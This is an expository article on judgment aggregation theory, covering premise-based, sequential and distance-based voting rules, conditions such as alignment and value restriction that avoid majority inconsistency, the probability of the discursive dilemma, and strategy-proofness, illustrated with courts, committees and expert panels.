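The main argument for independence is the one Dietrich gave for separate votes, that they are harder to manipulate. A rule never rewards misreporting exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence also limits the power of whoever sets the agenda. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, note that under independence, adding or removing other propositions cannot change the group's decision on a given proposition.

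The usual objection to independence is that it ignores people's reasons. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, calls one proposition *relevant* to another if people's judgments on the first matter for the group's judgment on the second. Independence treats every proposition as relevant only to itself, which rules out some ordinary procedures. Suppose three voters grade a politician as bad, good or excellent, and the group adopts the median grade. If each voter gives a different grade, the result is "good". If the voter who said "bad" switches to "excellent", the result is "excellent". Both times, the same voter is the only one who accepts "the politician is good", but the group accepts it only the first time.

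We can describe an example from Everaere and colleagues in terms of witnesses. Six investigators must judge whether each of five witnesses is truthful and whether at least one of the five is lying. In one case, all six think that someone is lying. Four trust the first witness, while five trust each of the others. The natural conclusion is that the first witness is the liar. In another case, the four who trusted the first witness trust all five, and the other two investigators trust none. The majority judgments are now consistent, with all five witnesses judged truthful. The same people trust the first witness in both cases, so an independent rule must reach the same verdict on that witness in both.

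Dietrich proposes a compromise in which the group's judgment on a proposition may depend only on people's judgments on propositions relevant to it. If validity and breach are relevant to liability, for example, the court may use the votes on them to decide liability. This weaker condition allows more rules, but Dietrich proves four impossibility theorems for it. They apply even though he requires the group to respect an agreement only when people also share the reasons for it.

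### Voting on the premises

*Premise-based voting* requires the group to divide its agenda into premises and conclusions. The group takes a majority vote on each premise and then accepts every conclusion that the accepted premises entail. In the original contract case, this procedure makes the defendant liable.

This procedure guarantees a consistent result only if the premises are suitable. If the group treats every proposition as a premise, the procedure is just ordinary majority voting. Endriss describes a suitable choice for an odd number of people, in which the premises are the basic sentences, which contain no "and", "or" or "if", and their negations. The agenda must include every basic sentence that appears in its compound propositions. The majority then decides whether each basic sentence is true, which settles the compound ones, so the result is complete and consistent.

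Other choices of premises can leave questions open. For example, if the flood panel votes only on the river and the levee and denies either premise, nothing follows about flooding, because heavy rain could still flood the town. The panel can then leave the question open or vote on it directly. That vote cannot create a contradiction, because either answer is compatible with the panel's findings.

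A court can instead vote only on the conclusions. This *conclusion-based* procedure leaves the premises undecided. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that this may be enough in law but is unacceptable as a general method, because the result is always incomplete.

The choice of premises can affect the outcome. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its number of workers and its GDP:

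| | Productivity (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billions of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Second expert | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Third expert | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of their estimates of productivity and the number of workers, but the median GDP estimate is not the product of the other two medians. If the panel takes the medians for productivity and the number of workers as its premises, it must put GDP at 2,756 billion euros. If it takes productivity and GDP, it must put the number of workers at about 27.4 million. If it takes the number of workers and GDP, it must put productivity at about 111,500 euros. Dietrich and List think the choice of premises is easy when some variables clearly determine the others. In a system as interconnected as an economy or the climate,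 there may be no such variables.

### Voting in sequence

A group can also decide propositions one at a time, with earlier decisions constraining later ones. This procedure, *sequential voting*, requires an order for the propositions and a threshold for each. The group votes on a proposition only if its earlier decisions neither entail nor contradict it. It accepts entailed propositions without a vote and never accepts contradicted ones, so the result is always consistent.

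Many groups work this way in practice. The political party that announced tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June had already limited what it could decide about other spending in September. Dietrich and List point out that earlier decisions may be legally binding, serve as precedents or be impractical to reverse. The order need not be chronological, since a group may also give priority to propositions it regards as reasons for the others.

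But the order can determine the result. Dietrich and List imagine a government of three ministers who must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction (a), whether to take action against it (b), and whether action is right if and only if the country has such weapons.

| | a | b if and only if a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | yes | yes | yes |
| Second minister | no | no | yes |
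| Third minister | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent. If the ministers vote on the weapons first and the principle second, they conclude that the country has no weapons and that action requires weapons, so they must decide against action. If they vote on action first and the principle second, they decide to act and must conclude that the country has the weapons, although two of the three ministers think it does not. Dietrich and List find the second result more disturbing, because the government draws a factual conclusion from its decision about what to do.

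The ministers reach a third result if they vote on the weapons and then on action. They judge that there are no weapons, decide to act anyway and must then reject the principle. Each of the three results is identical to one minister's judgment set, so whoever sets the order can choose which minister prevails.

#### When the order does not matter

Dietrich and List prove that the order of the propositions never affects the result if and only if the ordinary quota rule with the same thresholds is consistent and deductively closed. In that case the sequence is unnecessary, because separate votes would give the same judgments. Under simple majority voting with an odd number of voters, at least three, the order can affect the result whenever the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with more than two members.

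If the quota rule is consistent but not closed, the order can determine whether the group accepts a proposition or leaves it open, but it cannot turn acceptance into denial. In the earlier example, a court of 100 judges needs 67 votes, and 34 judges accept both conditions, 33 only validity and 33 only breach. If the court starts with the two conditions, it accepts both and must then accept liability. If it starts with liability, neither side has enough votes, so it leaves the question open. It then accepts both conditions without returning to liability.

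#### Choosing the order

The *ranked-agenda* rule considers the propositions with the most votes first, so the chair does not choose the order. Everaere and colleagues trace it to Nicolaus Tideman's "ranked pairs" method for elections. Suppose a court has seven judges. Three accept both validity and breach, two accept only validity, and two accept only breach. Each condition has five votes and the denial of liability has four, so the court accepts the two conditions first and must then find the defendant liable. Everaere and colleagues argue that a proposition with more votes is more likely to be true, at least if the voters are reliable and independent. But the rule does not help the three ministers, because their majorities are all two to one.

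A group may also have only a partial order of priority among propositions. Dietrich represents this order by a graph that shows which propositions are premises for which others. The group decides each proposition after its premises, within the limits set by its decisions on them, so it need not choose which of two unrelated premises comes first. Premise-based and sequential voting are special cases of such *priority rules*.

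### Closing the majority's judgments

A group could take all the votes at once, rather than in order, and then add whatever the accepted propositions entail. As with the court of 100 judges, adding these propositions creates no contradiction if the accepted ones are consistent. For example, when the fourth judge joined the original court, this rule would have added the missing finding of liability.

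In the original case, by contrast, the majority's judgments are inconsistent, so in classical logic they entail every proposition on the agenda. The court would find the defendant both liable and not liable, and would accept both answers to any unrelated question.

We could try to limit the damage by adding only what consistent subsets of the majority set entail. This protects the unrelated questions but not the contract case. There, any two of the majority's three judgments are consistent and entail the negation of the third, so the court again accepts both sides of all three questions.

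Sequential voting explains why this happens. Dietrich and List prove that the group accepts a proposition under at least one order of voting if and only if some consistent part of its ordinary judgment set entails that proposition. Adding everything that consistent parts entail therefore combines the results of all possible orders. For the three ministers, this would combine three incompatible judgment sets.

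### Keeping part of the majority's judgments

If the majority's judgments are inconsistent, the group can drop some of them. A *maximal consistent subset* is a consistent subset of these judgments that would become inconsistent if we added back any omitted judgment. The contract case has three, each omitting one of p, q and not-(p-and-q). Completing them gives the three judges' judgment sets.

Lang and colleagues distinguish these subsets from those with the greatest possible number of propositions. A rule can use either kind, and the choice makes no difference in the contract case, but it does in an example adapted from Endriss. Suppose 21 engineers investigate why a machine stopped. They all know that the pump broke, both valves stuck, or all three sensors failed. One engineer blames only the pump, ten blame only the valves, and ten blame only the sensors. The agenda has a separate proposition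 for each of the six parts, and for each part a majority finds nothing wrong.

The panel can restore consistency by giving up its view of the pump, of both valves or of all three sensors, so there are three maximal consistent subsets. The largest subset omits only the view of the pump. A rule that keeps as many majority judgments as possible therefore leads to the conclusion that the pump is at fault, although 20 of the 21 engineers think it is fine. The rule gives a majority of 20 to 1 the same weight as a majority of 11 to 10.

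### Minimising disagreement

*Distance-based voting* takes the size of each majority into account. The group adopts the admissible judgment set with the smallest total distance to its members' sets, where distance is again the number of propositions on which two sets differ. This is often called the Kemeny rule, after a method for combining rankings that John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

For the agenda {p, q, p-and-q}, there are four admissible sets. With the three judges of the original contract case, their totals are:

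| Possible result | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, p-and-q} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {p} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {q} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ∅ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's set {p, q} has a total of only 3, but it is not deductively closed. The three judges' own sets tie for the best total among the admissible sets, so the court needs a tie-breaker to decide whether the defendant is liable.

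Larger courts may have no tie. With the seven judges above, {p, q, p-and-q} has the lowest total, 8, while {p} and {q} have 10 each and ∅ has 13, so the defendant is liable. But suppose that, out of 101 judges, one accepts both conditions, 50 accept only validity and 50 accept only breach. Then {p} and {q} tie for the lowest total with 102, while ∅ has 103 and {p, q, p-and-q} has 200. The court must break the tie to decide which condition to deny, but the defendant is not liable either way because neither set includes p-and-q. Premise-based voting would have held him liable even though 100 judges reject p-and-q.

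Monjardet's result about total distances implies that distance-based voting agrees with majority voting on order filters when the number of people is odd. Accepting exactly the propositions that a majority accepts minimises the total disagreement, and on order filters the resulting set is always admissible.

The same argument applies to any agenda when the majority's judgments are consistent. Rules that adopt the majority's judgments in all such cases are called *majority-preserving*. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) shows that some other distance-based rules lack this property. One is the earlier rule that minimises the greatest distance to any individual instead of the total distance. If four bridge inspectors accept nothing and a fifth accepts all of a, b, c and d, that rule chooses {a, c} or {c, d}, which lie halfway between the two views,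 even though the majority's judgments are consistent.

Another variant measures the distance between two judgment sets by the number of steps needed to get from one to the other through admissible sets that lie between them. Judge B need only change her mind about the breach to agree with Judge A, so their sets are one step apart even though they differ on two propositions. Under this measure, {p, q, p-and-q} has a total distance of 2 and wins the original contract case outright. This rule is not majority-preserving either.

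The ordinary distance-based rule also depends on how the agenda divides a question. For the stopped machine, the total distance is 70 for blaming the pump, 53 for the valves and 54 for the sensors. The rule ranks the pump last, but it ranks the valves ahead of the sensors only because there are two valves and three sensors. If the agenda had one proposition for each cause, the valves and the sensors would tie.

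#### Belief merging

Computer scientists studied a similar problem, *belief merging*, before the modern theory of judgment aggregation existed. Several experts each supply a collection of statements, called a knowledge base, and the aim is to combine them into one consistent collection. According to Endriss, one early approach was to pool all the statements and choose a maximal consistent subset.

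Endriss notes that this approach does not track who supplied which statement, so it cannot give people equal weight. In the contract case, the three judges between them accept both answers to every question, so every complete and consistent judgment set is a maximal consistent subset of their combined judgments. One of these sets denies both conditions, which no judge does. Adding 98 more judges who agree with Judge A would not change these subsets. Distance-based methods, which researchers in belief merging also developed, avoid this problem because each person contributes separately to the total distance.

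The two fields still make different assumptions. Belief merging usually has no agenda, because the experts need not address the same questions. The merged beliefs may also have to satisfy a constraint that the individual experts' beliefs need not satisfy.

### How hard it is to find the result

A group can find the result of a quota rule quickly by counting votes. Endriss explains that premise-based voting is also fast if the premises are basic sentences, since the group only has to count votes and check which compound propositions are then true. However, *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* reports that it is computationally hard to determine whether premise-based voting with a given choice of premises will always give a single result.

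Distance-based voting is much harder to compute on large agendas, because the number of admissible judgment sets can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Finding its result is among the hardest problems in the class Θ₂ᵖ. A computer could solve the problems in this class quickly if it had instant answers to questions such as "can this formula be true?", and the number of questions it would need grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

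In *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020) study eleven rules that work on every agenda and always give consistent results. All eleven are at least as hard to compute as the Kemeny rule. The rule that keeps the largest consistent part of the majority's judgments is exactly as hard. The ranked-agenda rule and the rule based on all maximal consistent subsets belong to a higher complexity class, and the rules that count steps between admissible sets belong to an even higher one.

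These results describe the worst cases, so a group may still be able to use the rules. A court with four admissible judgment sets can compare them by hand. For larger problems, *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo) gives exact algorithms for nine hard rules, including the Kemeny and ranked-agenda rules. In tests on real-world preference data, these algorithms handled much larger problems than an earlier approach could.

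### Which rules track the truth

A consistent judgment set can still be false, so Dietrich and List also ask which rules are likely to give correct answers. They begin with an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907. About 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses varied widely. The median was 1,207 pounds, nine pounds more than the true weight.

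Dietrich and List study the *median rule*, which adopts the median estimate for each quantity and is the same as majority voting on yes-or-no questions. They first assume that people form their judgments independently, that they are equally reliable, and that each person has less than a 50% chance of overestimating any given quantity and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. On a yes-or-no question, this means being right more than half the time. They prove that the median rule's probability of being right then increases with group size and approaches 1. Since the truth is consistent, the probability of an inconsistent result approaches 0.

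This would remove the discursive dilemma for large groups, but the assumptions are very demanding. As List says in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), people often "rely on similar information, influence one another, or react to the same external factors". If the shared evidence is misleading, making the group larger may only make a wrong answer more likely.

Dietrich and List therefore prove a second theorem, which allows for misleading evidence as long as helpful evidence is at least as likely. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy usually approaches a limit below 100%. Suppose the evidence is helpful in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest, and each judge has a 60% chance of being right when it is helpful and a 40% chance when it is misleading. A single judge is then right 56% of the time. As the court grows, its accuracy approaches 80%, because a very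 large court is almost always right when the evidence is helpful and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

A majority can also be reliable about the premises but unreliable about the conclusion. Suppose a defendant really is liable, and each of 101 judges has a 60% chance of being right about validity and, independently, a 60% chance of being right about the breach. Each judge then has only a 36% chance of accepting both. For each condition, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right, but the chance that a majority finds the defendant liable is below 1%, and the contradiction becomes more likely as judges are added.

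Premise-based voting does much better here, reaching the correct verdict about 96% of the time. Dietrich and List say it tracks the truth reasonably well on the premises if people tend to be competent about them. But a direct vote on liability is safer for defendants who are not liable. If the contract was valid but there was no breach, the same 101 judges would wrongly hold the defendant liable about 2% of the time under premise-based voting, and almost never in a direct vote.

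## Which patterns of opinion avoid inconsistency, and how often it arises

The rules that judge propositions together all replace majority voting, but some groups may not need a replacement. The impossibility theorems apply to rules that must work for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets, and a real group may produce only some of these profiles. For example, if every judge in the contract case thinks the contract was valid, everyone who accepts the breach also accepts liability, so the majorities cannot conflict.

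### Lining people up

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) defines a less trivial pattern, *unidimensional alignment*. A profile has this pattern if the people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who do not. The order must be the same for every proposition, but the dividing point and the supporters' side can vary.

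In List's example, five judges vote on validity, breach, liability and the legal doctrine that connects them:

| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Fourth judge | Fifth judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Breach | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Liable | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Doctrine | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

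The first judge holds the defendant liable without a valid contract, so she has to reject the doctrine. The majority's answers match those of the third judge, who stands in the middle.

In every aligned profile with an odd number of people, majority voting gives the group the median person's whole judgment set. For each proposition, everyone on at least one side of her agrees with her on whether to accept it, and together with her they form a majority. If her set is complete, consistent and deductively closed, so is the group's. She is not a dictator, because someone else may be the median in another profile.

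With an even number of people, the majority accepts exactly the propositions that both of the two middle people accept. This set is consistent and closed because it is the intersection of two consistent and closed sets. It leaves open only the questions on which the vote is tied.

The three judges in the original contract case cannot form such a line. Only Judge C denies validity, only Judge B denies the breach, and only Judge A accepts liability, so each of the three would need to occupy one of the line's two ends.

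List compares alignment, which puts people on a line, to a condition on preferences that the economist Duncan Black proposed in 1948. Black put the options on a line instead, and assumed that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Majority preferences then contain no cycles.

One can also line up the propositions instead of the people. In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2010) give the example of claims about the climate ordered from most pessimistic to most optimistic, with each expert accepting an unbroken stretch of them. The majority's judgments are then consistent. More than half the experts accept the first proposition on the line that has majority support, and more than half accept the last, so at least one expert accepts both and everything between them. She therefore accepts everything the majority accepts,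 and because her judgments are consistent, the majority's are too. When everyone's judgment set is complete and consistent, the propositions can be lined up in this way exactly when the people can. When some people leave questions open, lining up the propositions is the easier condition to meet.

#### Why the rule has to be majority voting

Dietrich and List prove that a group with structured opinions has very little choice of rule. Suppose the number of people is odd, and the rule is consistent, anonymous and neutral between accepting and rejecting each proposition. Suppose it also handles the simple profiles in which everyone either answers the same single question or says nothing, all of which are aligned. Then the rule must be majority voting, on any agenda without tautologies or contradictions.

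The first step is to show that such a rule is independent, so only the number of supporters matters. Suppose that k people, fewer than half of the group of n, were enough for the group to accept p. By neutrality, exactly one of k and n − k is enough for not-p. Whichever it is, there are enough people for k to accept p while that many others accept not-p, and the group would then accept both. So no minority can be enough for any proposition, and neutrality then implies that every majority is.

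### Value restriction

Dietrich and List also give a more general condition that doesn't involve a line. A profile is *value-restricted* if every minimal inconsistent set with two or more members contains two propositions that no individual accepts together.

To see why this prevents inconsistency, suppose the majority's judgments are inconsistent. They then contain a minimal inconsistent set, which has at least two members because nobody with consistent judgments accepts a contradiction. By value restriction, the set includes two propositions that nobody accepts together. But a majority accepts each of the two, and any two majorities share at least one person, so someone accepts both.

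For the court, the only minimal inconsistent set that matters is {p, q, not-(p-and-q)}, because a consistent judge never accepts both members of an inconsistent pair. The court satisfies value restriction if no judge accepts both validity and breach, no judge accepts only validity, or no judge accepts only breach. The dilemma therefore needs at least one judge of each of these three kinds, like Judges A, B and C. If one kind is missing, the remaining judges can always be lined up in the order that alignment requires, so value restriction and alignment are equivalent on this agenda.

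On other agendas, value restriction is easier to satisfy. The three weather forecasters each rejected a different proposition, so they cannot be ordered along a line either. But their questions are unconnected, so the only minimal inconsistent sets are pairs of a proposition and its negation. Their profile is therefore value-restricted.

The name comes from the economist Amartya Sen's condition on preferences, which requires that, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks third. Dietrich and List prove that their condition is equivalent to Sen's when the propositions compare options and everyone has a complete ranking. The earlier cycle among x, y and z violated Sen's condition because each option came first once, second once and third once.

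### Whether real groups have this structure

People can be aligned even if they disagree about the propositions themselves. List suggests that they may agree only on what divides them, such as how liberal or conservative one is. Dietrich and List call this "meta-agreement". Each person then has a position on a shared scale, and each proposition has a threshold at which people switch between accepting and rejecting it.

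It is unclear how common such agreement is. In his survey of the field, List raises the possibility that expert panels and ideologically well-structured societies are more homogeneous than large and diverse electorates. A single scale is also a demanding requirement when an agenda covers several subjects. Dietrich and List show that a separate scale for each minimal inconsistent set is enough to avoid inconsistency, so a voter can be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones.

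Alignment and value restriction each guarantee a consistent majority, but neither is necessary for one. In a large group, a few people can make either condition fail. For example, if a court consists of Judges A, B and C and 9,998 others who agree with A, both conditions fail, but the majority is still consistent.

A 1990 referendum in California, discussed in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002), provides some evidence against alignment. Voters decided three related propositions on the environment, accepting two and rejecting the third. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found that fewer than 6% of the voters in their sample had supported this exact combination. Voters could still have been aligned on the three propositions, because the median voter's views may be rare. But if the ballot had also asked whether to adopt the whole winning combination,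 and people had answered consistently with their other votes, a large majority would have said no. That would have contradicted the three separate results, so the voters could not have been aligned on the longer ballot.

#### Whether deliberation helps

Discussion might create the right structure in a group that lacks it. Suppose Judge A persuades Judge C that the contract was valid. Judge C already thinks that the conduct would have breached a valid contract, so he must now accept liability. The court then has an aligned profile, with two judges who accept everything and one who accepts only validity. Discussion can also have the opposite effect. If the court starts with those opinions and one of the two who accept everything comes to doubt that the contract was valid, the court ends up in the dilemma.

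In *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments*, List (2007) studies how deliberation could change people's minds consistently. He models it as a function from the profile before discussion to the profile after it, and adapts the conditions of the dictatorship theorems to this function. It must accept every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets, return only such profiles, preserve unanimous judgment sets and revise each proposition independently of the others. It must also take people's prior judgments into account at least sometimes. If the agenda has enough logical connections, the only function that meets these requirements is the one under which nobody ever changes their mind.

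Deliberation can make people's opinions inconsistent if they revise their view on each proposition independently. Suppose each judge in the contract case defers to the majority on each question. All three would then accept that the contract was valid and was breached but deny liability, so each judge would hold the contradiction that only the group held before. List concludes that successful deliberation must be "holistic", meaning that people revise their views on one proposition in light of their views on others. Judge C does this when he changes his verdict on liability because he has changed his mind about the contract.

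The theorem rules out one way of reaching alignment but does not show that holistic discussion produces it. Whether it does depends on whether people come to understand their disagreement in the same terms, which is an empirical question.

### How often majorities contradict themselves

If the structure is missing, the dilemma is possible but may still be rare. In the simplest model, three judges decide independently, and each is equally likely to accept both validity and breach, only validity, only breach, or neither. This gives 4^3 = 64 equally likely profiles. The dilemma arises when one judge accepts both, another accepts only validity, and the third accepts only breach, which can happen in six ways. Its probability is therefore 6/64, or about 9.4%.

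The probability rises with the size of the court: it is about 22% for 11 judges and 25% for 31, and it approaches exactly one quarter. In a very large court with an odd number of judges, each condition has a 50% chance of winning a majority, and the two votes are nearly independent, so both conditions pass about a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of the judges accept both conditions, so a majority for liability is extremely unlikely.

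The one-quarter limit depends on the four kinds of judge being exactly equally likely. List calculated what happens when they are not:

| Chance that a judge accepts both / only validity / only breach / neither | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
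| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the second row, each judge has a 51% chance of accepting each condition but a 26% chance of accepting both. As the court grows, the vote shares approach these figures, and the probability of a contradiction approaches 1. In the third row, the chance of accepting the breach is 49%, so a large court almost always denies the breach and avoids the contradiction. The fourth and fifth rows differ mainly in whether the chance of accepting liability is just below or just above one half. Such small differences hardly matter for small courts, but for very large ones they determine whether the probability of a contradiction approaches 0 or 1.

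#### Reliable judges

These probabilities may reflect how often the judges are right. List shows that when both conditions are true and the judgments are independent, a contradiction becomes almost certain in large courts if each judge's chance of being right on each condition is between 50% and √0.5, or about 71%. The earlier court whose judges were right 60% of the time falls in this range. Above 71%, each judge is more likely than not to be right about both conditions, so a majority of a large court will almost certainly accept liability too.

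When all the conditions are true, judges must be more accurate as the number of conditions grows. For the contradiction to disappear in large courts, each judge must be right about each condition more than 79% of the time if there are three conditions, and more than 93% of the time if there are ten. If any condition is false, judges only need to be right more than half the time, because as the court grows, the majority will eventually reject the false condition and the contradiction will disappear.

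All this assumes that a judge's errors about the two conditions are independent. At the opposite extreme, suppose each judge is either right about both or wrong about both. If both conditions are true, every judge accepts both or neither. If only validity is true, every judge accepts only validity or only breach. The judges never hold more than two different sets of opinions, so the profile is value-restricted and the dilemma cannot occur. Real judges are probably somewhere in between, since someone who misreads a contract may well misjudge both its validity and what would breach it.

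In List's model, the chance of a cycle in preferences approaches 0 as the electorate grows if each voter is even slightly more likely to put the correct option first than any other. But if each voter is only slightly more likely than not to judge each of two true conditions correctly, the dilemma becomes almost certain. List thinks this fits the scarcity of documented cycles and the result in California, though he calls both anecdotal evidence.

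#### People with different starting points

List's calculations give everyone the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, drop this assumption. In their model, each person has an underlying judgment, and these judgments can depend on one another in any way. Independent random noise then alters them. Under mild conditions, they prove that the likelihood of the dilemma in a group of n people behaves in one of four ways:

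- It is zero.
- It shrinks exponentially as n grows.
- It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- It stays at or above some fixed positive level.

The last category includes both a probability that stays at 25% and one that approaches 100%, so we can't tell from the category alone how serious the problem is. The second and third categories differ considerably, because a probability that shrinks like 1/√n can still matter in quite large groups.

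The slower rate can arise even in a simple court. Suppose one judge always accepts both conditions, and each of the others tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept only validity or only breach. If the total number of judges is odd, both conditions win a majority only when the coin-tossers split evenly. This has a chance of about 8% with 101 judges and 4% with 401, so making the court about four times as large only halves the risk.

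## Misreporting judgments to change the outcome

All the results so far assume that the group knows its members' judgment sets, but it knows only what they report. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get an outcome they like better by reporting a judgment set other than their own, whatever the others report.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A person has an opportunity if the group disagrees with her about some proposition when she reports truthfully, but would agree with her about it if she reported something else. They prove that a rule defined for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets gives no one such an opportunity if and only if it is independent and monotonic.

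Suppose a rule satisfies independence and monotonicity, and Judge A accepts p but the court does not. By independence, her reports on other propositions do not affect the court's judgment on p. She can change her report on p only by withdrawing her support, and by monotonicity that cannot make the court accept p. The same reasoning applies if the court accepts p and she does not.

If a rule is not independent, there are two profiles in which the same people accept p but the group reaches different judgments on it. If we replace the first profile's judgment sets with the second's, one person at a time, the group's judgment on p changes at some step, although the person whose set we replaced has the same view of p in both sets. So the group disagrees with her about p under exactly one of her two sets. If that is her true set, she can bring the group into agreement with her by reporting the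 other. This argument requires the rule to work for every profile, because the intermediate profiles must be admissible too. If a rule is independent but not monotonic, someone's support for p can make the group stop accepting p, so a person who accepts p may gain by hiding it.

Whether people use an opportunity to change the outcome by misreporting depends on what they want. Dietrich and List assume that a person likes one result at least as much as another if it agrees with her judgments wherever the other does. Under this assumption, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it offers no such opportunities, so the strategy-proof rules on the universal domain are the independent and monotonic ones. The assumption still allows someone who accepts both p and q to prefer a result that agrees with her only on p to one that agrees with her only on q, or the reverse.

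The assumption suits people who want the group to believe what they think is true, but not the owner of an oil company who believes that emissions cause global warming and whose taxes will rise if the group believes it too. Even a dictatorship is not strategy-proof for people like him, because as dictator he would misreport his belief.

### Misreporting a premise

Premise-based voting is not independent, because the votes on the premises determine the conclusion. In Dietrich and List's example, a university committee must decide whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires being good at both teaching and research.

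| | Good at teaching | Good at research | Deserves tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Result of truthful premise votes | yes | yes | yes |
| Result if the third member denies good research | yes | no | no |

The third member thinks the candidate is a good researcher but does not deserve tenure. She blocks the appointment by voting against the research. The second member could do the same by voting against the teaching.

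They have a reason to do this if they are *outcome-oriented*, that is, if they care only about the tenure decision. If they are *reason-oriented* and care only about the findings on teaching and research, premise-based voting is strategy-proof, because the committee decides each premise by an ordinary majority vote. Supporters of deliberative democracy often favour premise-based voting and expect deliberation to make people reason-oriented. If it doesn't, premise-based voting gives people a reason to misreport their judgments.

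Voting only on the conclusion is strategy-proof for both kinds of people. Dietrich and List also find that when everyone is outcome-oriented, the two procedures can be expected to reach the same decision. A member can never do better than to accept both premises if they favour tenure and reject both if they oppose it. If everyone votes this way, each premise passes exactly when a majority favours tenure. This committee would then refuse tenure and record that the candidate is good at neither teaching nor research, although two of its three members believe the candidate is good at teaching and two believe the candidate is good at research.

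Requiring strategy-proofness can also force a dictatorship. On a path-connected agenda, dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that always give complete and consistent results and allow each proposition to be accepted under some judgments and rejected under others. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the counterpart for elections in the 1970s. The judgment result applies to the tenure committee if the committee also votes on the rule connecting tenure to teaching and research, and reads "if and only if" as classical logic does. Groups can avoid dictatorship by leaving questions open, as supermajority rules do. They can also avoid it if their members' opinions are aligned, because majority voting is then consistent and strategy-proof.

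### Preferences over order filters

If every implication has a single premise, majority voting respects the implications and is independent and monotonic, so a group can have both closure and strategy-proofness. Savaglio and Vannucci sought all the strategy-proof rules for such agendas, and for distributive lattices in general.

They start from a notion of *betweenness*. In a lattice, C lies between A and B if it is at or above their meet and at or below their join. For order filters, this means

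A∩B ⊆ C ⊆ A∪B

so C contains everything that A and B share and nothing that both leave out. On the bridge agenda, {c, d} lies between {a, c} and {d}, but {b, c, d} does not, because neither {a, c} nor {d} contains b. Equivalently, C lies between A and B when the median of the three is C.

A preference is *single-peaked* if it has a unique favourite, here the person's own judgment set, and respects betweenness. Savaglio and Vannucci consider two ways of respecting it:

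- The *compromise condition*, which they call unimodality, requires that a set lying between two others is never worse than both of them.
- The *closeness condition*, which they call locally strict unimodality, requires that a set lying between the person's favourite and some other set is strictly better than that other set.

Suppose the agenda contains only two unrelated propositions, p and q, and someone's judgment set is {p}. Each condition then allows three rankings:

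| | Best | Then | Then | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise condition | {p} | {p, q} | ∅ and {q} tied | – |
| | {p} | ∅ | {p, q} and {q} tied | – |
| | {p} | ∅, {q} and {p, q} tied | – | – |
| Closeness condition | {p} | {p, q} | ∅ | {q} |
| | {p} | ∅ | {p, q} | {q} |
| | {p} | ∅ and {p, q} tied | {q} | – |

No ranking satisfies both conditions. The closeness condition requires ranking {q} below both ∅ and {p, q}, but the compromise condition rules this out because {q} lies between them.

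Savaglio and Vannucci think the compromise condition is the more natural one for a lattice, but this is debatable for judgments. A person who just counts the group's mistakes will rank {q} last, since it is wrong about both propositions, and the compromise condition excludes her. The closeness condition, a strict version of what Dietrich and List assume, allows her. The theorem holds under either condition, so the choice doesn't affect which rules are strategy-proof.

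### Medians and phantom voters

Under both conditions, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when the result of a truthful report always lies between the person's own judgment set and the result of any misreport she could make. This means that a misreport can change the group's judgment on a proposition only from one she agrees with to one she disagrees with.

To see why the compromise condition requires this, suppose that for some misreport the truthful result does not lie between a person's own set and the result of the misreport. She may like her own set best, rank all other sets in that range equal second, and rank everything else last. This preference satisfies the compromise condition, and she gains by misreporting because she ranks the truthful result last.

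The requirement leads to a formula for the result. Suppose every report is fixed except one person's, X. Let L be the result if she accepts nothing and H the result if she accepts the whole agenda. Whatever she reports, the group accepts everything in L and nothing outside H. It accepts a proposition that is in H but not in L exactly when she does. The result is therefore L ∪ (X∩H), which is the median of L, X and H.

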